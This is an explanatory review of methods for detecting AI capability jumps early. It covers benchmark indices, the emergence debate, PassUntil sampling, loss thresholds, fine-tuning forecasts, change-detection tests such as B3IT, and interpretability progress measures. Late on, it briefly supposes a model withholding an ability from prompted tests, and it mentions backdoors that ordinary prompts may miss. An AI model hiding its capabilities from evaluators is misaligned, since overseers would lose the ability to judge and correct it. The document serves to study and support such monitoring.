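Combining benchmarks into one index can reduce the distortion from any single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope, so a test with many easy questions need not distort the whole scale. The capability estimates rise roughly in a straight line over time, although the fitting procedure uses no dates. They also predict the logarithm of METR's task horizons well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. The estimated annual gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of repeated fits that left out random benchmarks.

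The unit still depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the scores about equally well, but implies different amounts of progress near the floor and ceiling. The choice of benchmarks also matters, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. But METR's time horizons show a speed-up of about 1.75 times in the same year, close to the 1.95 from the combined index, so the 2024 acceleration is unlikely to be only an artefact of one scale, at least for mathematics and programming.

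A single index also hides differences between skills. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but near chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many models do the opposite. One number can't represent both patterns, so its revised index uses four. Like the average of 50 benchmarks described earlier, a single index would barely move if one skill jumped.

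Epoch AI revised its index again in November 2026, adopting a Bayesian method to better justify its uncertainty estimates. That month it also tested six models on real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index, met the standard it expects of employees.

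## How much earlier can finer behavioural tests see a change?

Accuracy reveals changes late partly because it discards most of the information in a model's answers. A tester can recover some of that information without examining the model's internals, for example by sampling thousands of answers to each question, recording probabilities or comparing whole distributions of text. How much earlier this reveals a change depends on whether abilities really appear suddenly or only look sudden on coarse tests, which researchers have debated since 2022.

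### The dispute over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

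A flat curve misled at least one group of developers. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, with one worked example in its prompt. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that emergent abilities appear suddenly because of the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of a completely correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A test that gives no partial credit therefore shows a jump, even though p rises steadily.

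Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six emergent tasks, the models' log loss improved at scales where their scores were still flat. But they noted that this improvement did not explain why the scores eventually jumped, or predict when they would. They also found jumps on classification tasks, which a lack of partial credit does not explain.

Some jumps persist under continuous metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested checkpoints of three models on MMLU and a Chinese equivalent, C-Eval. Accuracy stayed at chance until the *pretraining loss*, the average log loss on the training text, fell to about 2.2. The probability assigned to the right answer also began to rise only around then. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* also found that jumps on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of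 everyday knowledge, persisted under a metric based on probabilities.

The Brier score, a third measure that Du and colleagues used, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. On four-choice questions, a model that is completely confident in a random choice averages 1.5, while one that gives every choice 25% scores 0.75.

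A jump that persists under two continuous metrics may still disappear under another. Du and colleagues compare the right answer's probability with random guessing, so they probably rescaled the probabilities of the listed choices to sum to one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found on other benchmarks that this rescaling removes much of the trend with compute. The probability before rescaling might therefore show progress earlier on MMLU too.

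In 2026 both explanations still have support, and they are compatible. A pass mark can produce a jump, but it can't explain the one Howe found in the Pythia models, because that jump was on a continuous measure. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, note that even the 2023 critique allowed for some genuine discontinuities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

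If a jump comes from the metric, a finer metric on the same questions will give earlier warning. If the model's probabilities stay flat until a threshold, the tester needs a different kind of test.

### Counting one success in 100,000

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured success rates that ordinary tests record as zero. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two pass, then divides passes by attempts. If the first pass comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 40,000. They usually stopped after 100,000 attempts if nothing had passed.

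They then extrapolated these rates to larger models. If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of model size N, the success rate should be roughly

exp(−cN^−α),

where c and α are constants estimated from small models. With an α of 0.5, for example, a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would need 25 times as many parameters to succeed once in ten. That could give a developer a lot of warning.

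Hu and colleagues tested this on models they trained themselves. They used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and Emoji Movie, which asks for the film that a string of emojis represents.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
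| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

These predictions are impressive, but they extrapolate only a short distance. The target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used for fitting and, by my calculation, about 2.6 times the training compute. It still failed at least 94% of the time on every task, so the predictions were of low success rates rather than a jump. For the hardest questions, the predictions in the table also used the loss on correct answers, and measuring that loss requires grey-box access.

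The method worked less well on eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns given in the prompt. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues did not predict the faster growth, which is the kind of change an early-warning system most needs to forecast. They could fit it afterwards by assuming that two internal mechanisms contribute to each answer. They warn that a trend from small models may fail if a stronger mechanism, not yet visible, takes over in larger ones.

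Tracking low success rates also takes many attempts. Detecting a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would take about 49,000 attempts, compared with the 48 calculated earlier for a rise from 1% to 10%. That many attempts is feasible for short programs that a computer can check. But at AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per cybersecurity task, 100,000 attempts at one task could use 250 billion tokens.

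PassUntil also works only on tasks where guessing almost never succeeds. On four-choice questions, random guessing would hide any small improvement.

### Forecasting from the training loss

Pretraining loss usually falls along a predictable curve, so if an ability always appears at the same loss, a developer can estimate when a new model will acquire it. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 benchmarks, models with the same loss had about the same score, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

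Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved steadily from the start. Scores on the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems) stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. A developer could find this threshold by training a small model for a very long time, then use the threshold to forecast when a larger model will improve.

But at least one model must cross the loss threshold before anybody knows where it is. Du and colleagues say that results from models above the threshold cannot be extrapolated to abilities that appear below it. Their experiment found the threshold for jumps on familiar benchmarks and did not forecast any new jumps. Loss also does not distinguish between abilities that share a threshold, as mathematics and general knowledge did here.

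The threshold probably applies only to models with similar training. Loss depends on the text and how the tokenizer divides it, so a loss of 2.2 may not mean the same thing for two developers' models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* handled this by measuring the loss of two model series on a shared collection of text, which an outside tester with grey-box access could also do. Even for models trained the same way, loss may give little lead time, as with Howe's rule based on training loss.

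### Fine-tuning a weaker model

Fine-tuning makes a capability jump appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* used this to forecast jumps. The method evaluates models only by their answers, but it requires permission to change their weights and a set of examples of the capability.

The experimenters first fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with three billion parameters on different amounts of data. For each amount, they described performance as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to some value E, and rising in a straight line after that:

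performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

E is higher with more fine-tuning examples, and they described this shift with a second formula,

E(D) = k(log D)^a + C,

where D is the number of examples, and fitted all the constants together. Finally, they reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the forecast of the loss at which models will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

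The researchers checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They left out later checkpoints of the small model to measure how far ahead the method worked. It could predict jumps that took up to 4.3 times as much compute as the forecast used on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA (a grammar test), and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. If a training run uses compute at a steady rate, a fourfold lead would mean the forecast comes a quarter of the way to the jump, though the experiment compared models of different sizes.

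A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, which is not very strict. In the paper's example with Meta's LLaMA 2 models, lowering the loss by a further 0.15 nats takes an increase from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion, so a forecast off by 0.1 nats could be wrong about the required size by a factor of two or more. The error in size would be smaller for small models, whose loss falls faster as they grow, and many of the paper's forecasts were much closer than 0.1 nats.

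The experimenters knew about all four jumps in advance. They held back the larger models when fitting the formulas, but chose these benchmarks because larger models were known to succeed on them. In real use, a monitor would also run on tasks where no jump is coming, and the experiment did not measure how often the method would wrongly forecast one.

The LLaMA 2 example is closer to a real forecast. Even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. After fine-tuning models of three sizes, the experimenters predicted that performance would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model on which to test this prediction.

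They also don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused, or bring out an ability the model already has. They caution that the method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills, and for models with a different architecture or training method. A fourfold lead is useful, but they note that OpenAI has predicted performance a thousandfold in advance on tasks where models had already begun to improve.

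### Looking for changes in all the text

The methods described so far require someone to name an ability and write a test for it. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, instead look for sudden changes in whatever text a model produces. For each point in training, they average the output distributions of several checkpoints before it and several after it, then calculate how easily an ideal classifier could tell which group a text came from. The resulting score peaks where the output changes rapidly. It is 0 if the classifier could do no better than chance and 1 if it could always tell which group the text came from.

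The method needs no answer key, but it calculates the score from token probabilities, so it is grey-box. With black-box access, a tester could train a classifier on sampled text instead.

When Arnold and colleagues applied the score to Pythia checkpoints, it peaked at the start of training and again about 80,000 steps in. Comparing single neighbouring checkpoints on short prompts produced peaks near 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 steps. At each of these, the outputs changed sharply at one checkpoint and returned almost to normal at the next. A monitor that responded to every peak would have raised three alarms about changes that did not last.

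Averaging more checkpoints makes the score less sensitive to such outliers, but delays it. With six checkpoints on each side, the score for a given moment is available only after six more checkpoints. The method is therefore better suited to mapping a finished training run than to warning about the next jump.

Somebody also has to interpret the peaks, because a peak can have nothing to do with what a model can do. In another experiment, Arnold and colleagues gave Pythia models a single number as a prompt and found a peak between the prompts 2020 and 2021, where the output changed sharply. They suggest that this happens because the tokenizer encodes smaller numbers as one token and larger ones as two.

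Hong and Hong looked for a transition in a much smaller model, a transformer with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They used only its generated text, tracking word lengths, vocabulary and the numbers of real and invented words. Their preprint reports that several of these measures changed abruptly at the same point early in training, as the output turned from fragments into words. The training and validation losses showed no such transition.

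In this example, the text shows a change that is hidden in the average loss. But the measures are related, so their agreement is less striking than it sounds. Counting correct words also has the problem that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo identified. A word counts only if every letter is right, so a steady improvement in spelling could produce a fairly sudden rise in real words.

Neither experiment forecast the arrival of an ability. Arnold and colleagues searched for transitions that nobody had specified in advance, which is the right kind of test for an unfamiliar capability, but they did not connect the peaks they found during training to any particular ability.

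### Inputs on the edge between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, an inexpensive way to detect changes in models that companies offer over the internet, using only the first token or word of each reply. B3IT depends on *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely reply.

A model gives each possible token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest score. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, so each has a probability of 50%, and a small change in the weights raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises to only 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%. If one token had started with a much higher score, the same change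 would have had almost no effect at the lower temperature.

Once a tie breaks completely, each reply provides about 0.69 nats of evidence, so ten replies would reach the earlier threshold of 6.9 nats. Reaching the same threshold when accuracy rises from 25% to 27% would take about 6,600 questions. Choosing border inputs is an effective form of controlled sensing.

Rounding and small variations in the computation make exact ties fairly common in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. To find ties, B3IT sends random short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those whose replies differ. It then samples the chosen prompts 50 times to establish a baseline. Each later check samples five prompts three times and compares the replies with the baseline.

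Several prompts are needed because three replies to one prompt are weak evidence. If two tokens are still tied, all three replies will match 25% of the time. They will match on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on altered versions of nine models with up to nine billion parameters. They measured how well it separated changed models from unchanged ones on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.90 with hourly checks that cost about $2.20 a year. The next-best black-box method scored 0.61 at that price, and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning.

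The researchers also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. For one of these, the provider's records confirmed that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. The researchers did not know about this replacement in advance, but it was not a jump in ability.

An outside evaluator could use B3IT to decide when to repeat a capability test. During training it would be nearly useless, because it can detect the change from a single training step and checkpoints are thousands of steps apart. It would therefore raise an alarm at every checkpoint, and the tester would then have to find new border inputs.

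### Allowing for harmless changes

A test can avoid this problem by ignoring changes below a chosen size. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with an earlier version by giving both the same prompts. A separate program scores each reply for a behaviour such as toxicity, from 0 to 1.

The test works like a series of bets. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how the two models differ, then bets on the next batch. It starts with one unit of money, and each bet multiplies its money by an amount that depends on the new scores. If the models behave the same, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance of the money reaching 20 units is at most 5%, no matter how long the test runs. The tester can therefore check after every batch and raise an alarm if the money reaches 20 units.

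To allow for small differences, the test divides each payout by exp(ε), where ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. The bets make a profit in the long run only if the models differ by more than ε. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to how much Llama 3's translations changed when they added worked examples to the prompt. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a model trained for many languages, and detected a larger difference in nearly every run after 100 samples.

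They also removed the safety training from three models in stages and tested for changes in toxicity, with the test's tolerance set to zero. In the Llama 3 tests, 2,000 samples were enough to detect even the least altered checkpoints almost 80% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

That limit applies to one comparison. A developer who compares 20 checkpoints with the original would have to lower it to 0.25% per checkpoint to keep the total at 5%. The network would then have to multiply its money by 400, which takes twice as much evidence as a single comparison does.

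Fine-tuning can have unintended side effects, which the test can detect. When Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on a group of tasks that included describing code and recognising stereotypes, its toxicity rose more than that of a version deliberately made less likely to refuse requests. But they found this because they had already decided to measure toxicity. They also say the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which may never show up on ordinary prompts.

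### Which ability is coming?

A model is always changing during training, and a developer needs to know whether it is about to acquire an ability that matters. A test that is more sensitive to change doesn't show this. B3IT and the method of Arnold and colleagues work without a list of abilities, but their alarms don't identify any abilities either. Repeated sampling and fine-tuning can forecast a particular ability, but only after someone has chosen which one to test.

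One could reply that evaluators already have lists of the dangerous tasks that worry them most. Many of these tasks suit repeated sampling because a success, such as a working exploit, is very unlikely to come from guessing. A developer who starts measuring when a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts might get plenty of warning before it succeeds regularly.

I find this convincing for short tasks that a computer can mark, but less so for long ones, where each attempt is expensive and the chance of success may be tiny. If a task has 20 independent steps and a model completes each one half the time, it will finish the task about once in a million attempts. Testing the steps separately would take far fewer attempts, but the tester would have to know what the steps are and assume that success on each one carries over to the full task. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*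 describes a related approach by Zhang and colleagues, who use simpler proxy tasks whose results correlate with those of harder ones.

As with any prompted test, even 100,000 failures might provide very little evidence about an ability that the model withholds or that only fine-tuning can bring out.

For abilities that are not on any list, Arnold and colleagues suggest, as future work, monitoring the output distribution on many prompts about different topics. If the distribution suddenly changed only on prompts about cryptography, for example, evaluators would know to investigate that topic. They would still have to find out whether the model had become better at cryptography or had merely started to write about it differently.

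## What changes inside a model while its accuracy stands still?

Small neural networks sometimes train for thousands of steps without getting any better at *held-out* examples, which they don't train on, then master them quickly. In one form of this, called grokking and first reported by Power and colleagues in 2022, held-out accuracy rises only long after the network has memorised its training data. These networks are small enough for researchers to examine their internal workings and check whether anything useful was developing during the flat period.

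### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They used 113 positions instead of 12, so 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with 40,000 passes through the data. It quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around pass 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

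The finished network treats numbers as angles. For a number a and a frequency k, it computes the cosine and sine of w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. Standard trigonometric identities turn these values for a and b into the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b), which amounts to adding two rotations. Each possible answer c then gets a score of roughly

Σ cos(w_k(a + b − c)), summed over the frequencies k.

The correct answer scores highest because all its cosines equal 1. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 14 alone, an answer off by 8 would score 99.8% as much as the correct one, but with all five weighted equally, it would score only 28% as much. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

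Knowing the algorithm allowed them to define two *progress measures*, quantities computed from a model's internals that change steadily while a capability develops. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five frequencies it uses are kept, so it falls as the algorithm improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss when only those five are removed. On the training pairs, it stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises once the network relies on the algorithm.

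The two measures divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs. During circuit formation, it builds the algorithm, but its held-out accuracy stays low. During cleanup, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, removes the memorised answers. Held-out accuracy jumps only in this last phase, when the algorithm is already in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that, until then, noise from the memorised answers badly hampers the algorithm.

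During circuit formation, accuracy on the training and held-out pairs barely moved, but the outputs were probably changing, because the growing circuit adds to the scores from which the network computes its probabilities. A tester with grey-box access could collect those probabilities for all 12,769 pairs and look for the five frequencies in them, but would have to know which pattern to look for.

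### A different measure for each algorithm

The pattern is hard to know in advance, even for closely related tasks. Networks also grok modular multiplication, but the Fourier analysis that works for addition makes almost every frequency seem important. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that the network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. An analysis based on those exponents shows only a few important frequencies, as with addition.

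A progress measure that works for one operation may therefore fail for another. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) recommends one measure for addition, based on how few frequencies dominate, and a different one for multiplication. The task alone doesn't determine which measure to use, either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that changing the training settings can make a network learn a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task.

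Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies by examining a network that had already learned to add. A developer could use their measures to follow a later run on the same task, provided the new network learned the same algorithm. Developers cannot derive measures this way for a capability that no model has yet acquired, because there is no trained network to examine.

### Progress on a task where half the answer is worthless

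Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied *sparse parity*, a task on which accuracy barely reflects progress. Each input is a string of n bits, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network must find which k bits matter. With 50 bits and k = 3, there are 19,600 possibilities. A learner that has found two of the three still does no better than chance, because the third bit is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged.

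The training curves showed long periods of apparently no progress followed by a rapid fall in error. The network does not seem to have been trying combinations at random until it found the right one. If it had, some runs would have succeeded almost immediately by luck, but in a million trials none did. The time needed also depended much more on the network's initial weights than on which training examples it received.

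Gradient descent was making progress all along. The gradient for each input bit's weight depends on the correlation between the neuron's response and the product of the answer and that bit. A relevant bit cancels out of the answer, leaving a product of k − 1 bits, while an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits. In the cases Barak and colleagues analyse, the correlation with the shorter product is larger. This difference, the *Fourier gap*, makes the gradients for the relevant weights slightly larger, and training gradually amplifies the effect.

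Barak and colleagues prove that, for an idealised network, the error is at least 49% for nearly all of the training time before success. They drew new examples at every step, so the training and held-out losses were effectively the same, and both were flat. In two wide networks with polynomial activations, however, the error fell steadily from the start.

A black-box tester might have seen the hidden progress by flipping one input bit at a time and counting how often the answer changed. As the weights on the relevant bits grow, flipping those bits should change the answer more often, even while accuracy stays at 50%. This prediction follows from the mechanism, but Barak and colleagues' progress measure uses the weights instead.

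### Quiet features

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate steps of a calculation inside transformers. They trained models on ten tasks, including binary addition and searching through a graph, and never repeated a training example, so memorisation played no part. On six tasks, the loss on held-out examples stayed flat or fell slowly as training compute increased, then dropped quickly. Individual training runs showed similar drops.

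Naidu and colleagues tested for intermediate steps with *linear probes*, which base each reading on a weighted sum of the activations. For addition problems, for example, one probe was used to detect the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column. Before the loss dropped, probes could already read some carries better from the model being trained than from the same model with random weights. The researchers call information that appears this early a *quiet feature*.

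Binary addition shows why a carry can be useless on its own. Each digit of the sum is 1 if an odd number of three things are 1: the two input digits in that column and the carry. Someone who knows the carry but not the input digits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the sum digit. Computing a sum digit is therefore another case of sparse parity.

Naidu and colleagues also removed quiet features from the activations to test whether the models needed them. In 16-digit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing another feature, the next digit of the first number, had no effect at 16 digits but raised the loss to 0.79 at 32. A loss so close to zero means the model had already mastered addition, so the carry result is good evidence that finished models use the carry. It doesn't show that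 the carry affected any answers during the plateau. Many quiet features also became harder to read after the loss dropped, perhaps because the models switched to other representations.

The plateau appeared in a continuous loss, so a pass/fail threshold did not cause it. But the loss was averaged over the whole answer, and for addition, the probes usually detected quiet features at the first few positions before detecting them at later ones. Measuring the loss separately at each position might therefore have shown some progress earlier.

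### A plateau that shows in the text

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) describes experiments in which a black-box tester could have seen some change without access to probabilities. In the main task, a small transformer receives 16 numbers and must copy the first, then add each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Training and test loss were essentially the same because every batch was new, and both barely fell between steps 50 and 150.

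During the plateau, the model was learning which positions to attend to. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of its attention on the numbers needed for each answer rose noticeably before the loss dropped. To test whether attention mattered, they multiplied the attention on the right positions by ten from the start, which made learning faster. Halving it made learning slower. The plateau disappeared when they gave a new network the attention weights of a trained one, but not when they gave it the trained network's later layers.

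The model's answers also changed during the plateau. It had learned to copy the first number, so accuracy at that position was already high. It also tended to repeat itself, and by about step 50 roughly 80% of its outputs matched the next one. This repetition then decreased while the loss was still nearly flat. A tester could count repeated outputs without knowing the task, but Gopalani and Hu did not test whether repetition also falls in models that never learn the task.

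### Flat training loss, rising test accuracy

Sometimes only the training loss is flat, and an ordinary test shows the improvement. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31. They used an unusual training method with fixed-length steps, so the weights keep moving when the loss does not. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window they had chosen in advance, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

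The internal features became useful before the network used them well. At intervals, the researchers fitted a new output layer to these features, using only the training pairs. In every run, the refitted layer first recorded 90% accuracy on held-out pairs at update 6,500, while the networks themselves reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665. Someone monitoring only the networks' held-out accuracy would therefore have seen that level at least 3,000 updates later.

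However, the lead depends heavily on the set-up. In transformers trained with the same kind of updates, the refitted layer reached 50% accuracy *later* than the network in all 30 runs, by a median of 500 to 1,200 updates depending on the version. The flat training loss also depended on the set-up. When the researchers applied stricter conditions to one-layer networks, nine of ten runs met them at modulus 23, four at 31, and none at 47, 61 or 101.

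### A collapse before every task

Most of these measures depend on knowing something about the solution, but Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tested one that doesn't. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting sequences, comparing numbers, finding the parity of bits, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model. In 142 of these, the model acquired the task, defined as scoring at least 50% at three checkpoints in a row.

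The measure is *RankMe*, which estimates how many dimensions a model's activations occupy. For each task, Billa ran 200 examples through the model and put the activations of its last layer into a matrix. The singular values of this matrix describe how strongly the activations extend in each of several perpendicular directions. If pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, then

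RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Ten equal singular values give a RankMe of 10. If one singular value makes up 90% of the sum and another makes up the other 10%, RankMe is about 1.4.

RankMe fell sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 training steps, then recovered. On addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, which Billa classes as hard, RankMe always reached its lowest point before the model acquired the task. Retraining from two other random starting points gave the same result. Billa therefore calls RankMe a reliable precursor.

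The 100% rate is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The collapse happened on all eight tasks at all six model sizes, so it preceded anything a model learned later. An alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would also precede every task learned after that step. Billa also divided the tasks into easy and hard according to when models learned them relative to the early period in which the collapse happened.

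The exceptions fit this explanation. The 100% rate in the repeated runs covers only the middle level of difficulty. Another of Billa's tables appears to include all three levels, and there the rate is 89% (eight of nine cases) for the 25-million- and 85-million-parameter models. The exception is probably single-digit multiplication, which the larger model had acquired by step 500, while the collapse was still under way.

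An informative signal would also be absent when a model never learns the task. The smallest model never learned two-digit multiplication, and Billa left this case out of the precursor rate. The Pythia models provide a clearer test. On a logical deduction task, the 2.8-billion-parameter model reached 50% accuracy at step 143,000, while the 410-million-parameter model peaked at 28% and fell back to 4%. In both, RankMe collapsed at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, with similar lowest values of 7.8 and 6.8. An alarm based on this collapse would have been right about the larger model but false for the smaller one.

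Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps on the larger Pythia model. This seems to run from the recovery at step 1,000 to step 50,000, when accuracy was 24%, so it mostly reflects how long the model took to learn. It comes from a single task, chosen from seven candidates because the model learned it late, and Billa doesn't give the number of test questions. Early collapse appears to be common in language models regardless of what they go on to learn. Gopalani and Hu saw a related collapse in four Pythia models and in OLMo-2, where activations at different positions became nearly parallel.

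The depth of the collapse measured by RankMe distinguished hard tasks from easy ones, but it predicted the order in which a model would learn the hard tasks no better than chance, which limits its use as a warning. Billa also tried freezing one layer of the smallest model during the collapse. In one run, the model learned addition 14,000 steps later with the output layer frozen and 8,000 steps earlier with the input layer frozen. In another run, freezing either layer delayed it, so the experiment provides no reliable evidence that the collapse helps a model learn.

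### The probabilities moved first

Billa also recorded the log-probability of the correct answer, which a grey-box tester can see. The log-probability reached the midpoint between its initial and final values in a fifteenth to a third of the training steps that accuracy took to reach 50%. If accuracy reached 50% at step 5,700, the log-probability would have reached its midpoint between steps 380 and 1,900. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo described this effect of coarse metrics.

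Accuracy at the midpoint was only 0% to 15%, so Billa reasonably doesn't count reaching the midpoint as acquiring the task. But early warning requires a measure that moves before accuracy does. The table shows how often, on the hard tasks, RankMe reached its lowest point before the log-probability had completed a given share of its total rise.

| Model size | 25% of the rise | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
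| 405,000 parameters | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 100% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 100% |

The log-probability had always completed a quarter of its rise before RankMe reached its lowest point, and in the three larger models it had usually completed half. A tester with the token probabilities would therefore have seen a change earlier than someone measuring RankMe.

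This early movement may show only that the model had learned the format of the answers, not arithmetic. Billa's models choose from 41 characters, so a model that guesses uniformly gives the correct one a log-probability of −3.7. If it learns only that the answer is a digit, this rises to −2.3, which is 38% of the way to zero. A model that never learns to add could therefore reach the 25% mark.

### The local learning coefficient

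Billa compared RankMe with four other measures on the smallest model. One of them, the *local learning coefficient*, comes from singular learning theory, which studies models whose parameters can change in many ways without affecting the output. It measures the model's effective complexity near its current weights, and is low when many changes to the weights barely change the loss. Billa estimated it by taking 500 small, noisy training steps from each checkpoint, with a pull back towards that checkpoint, and averaging the rise in loss over the last 400.

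The local learning coefficient peaked around step 400 and then declined continuously, with no separate event before the model acquired a task. Billa concludes that it is not a precursor, and cites two other studies in which it changed at the same time as behaviour. But its peak, like RankMe's lowest point, came before the smallest model acquired any of the hard tasks. If reaching an extreme value early is enough to make a measure a precursor, the local learning coefficient should qualify too.

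Two of the remaining measures, the curvature of the loss and the variety of the gradients, also scored 100%, but Billa considers them too noisy for monitoring. When three or four measures all precede the same events, it is probably because a great deal changes early in training.

### What a probe can find without the model using it

Billa also used linear probes to check whether the activations contained the answers before the models could give them. At the last checkpoint before the smallest model acquired two-digit addition, that model answered 43% of questions correctly, while the probe scored 75%. This gap could come mostly from the scoring, because the model had to get the whole answer right, whereas the probe was scored on each character separately. A model that gets each character of a three-digit sum right 75% of the time, independently, gets the whole sum right 42% of the time.

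A probe can also do part of the task itself. Suppose a network with random weights preserves the digits of two numbers, a₁a₂ and b₁b₂, in its activations. A probe can tell which number is larger by checking whether 10a₁ + a₂ − 10b₁ − b₂ is positive. This calculation is linear, so the probe can learn it from examples even though the network has learned nothing about comparing numbers. Billa acknowledges that probes scored highly on number comparison even at the start of training.

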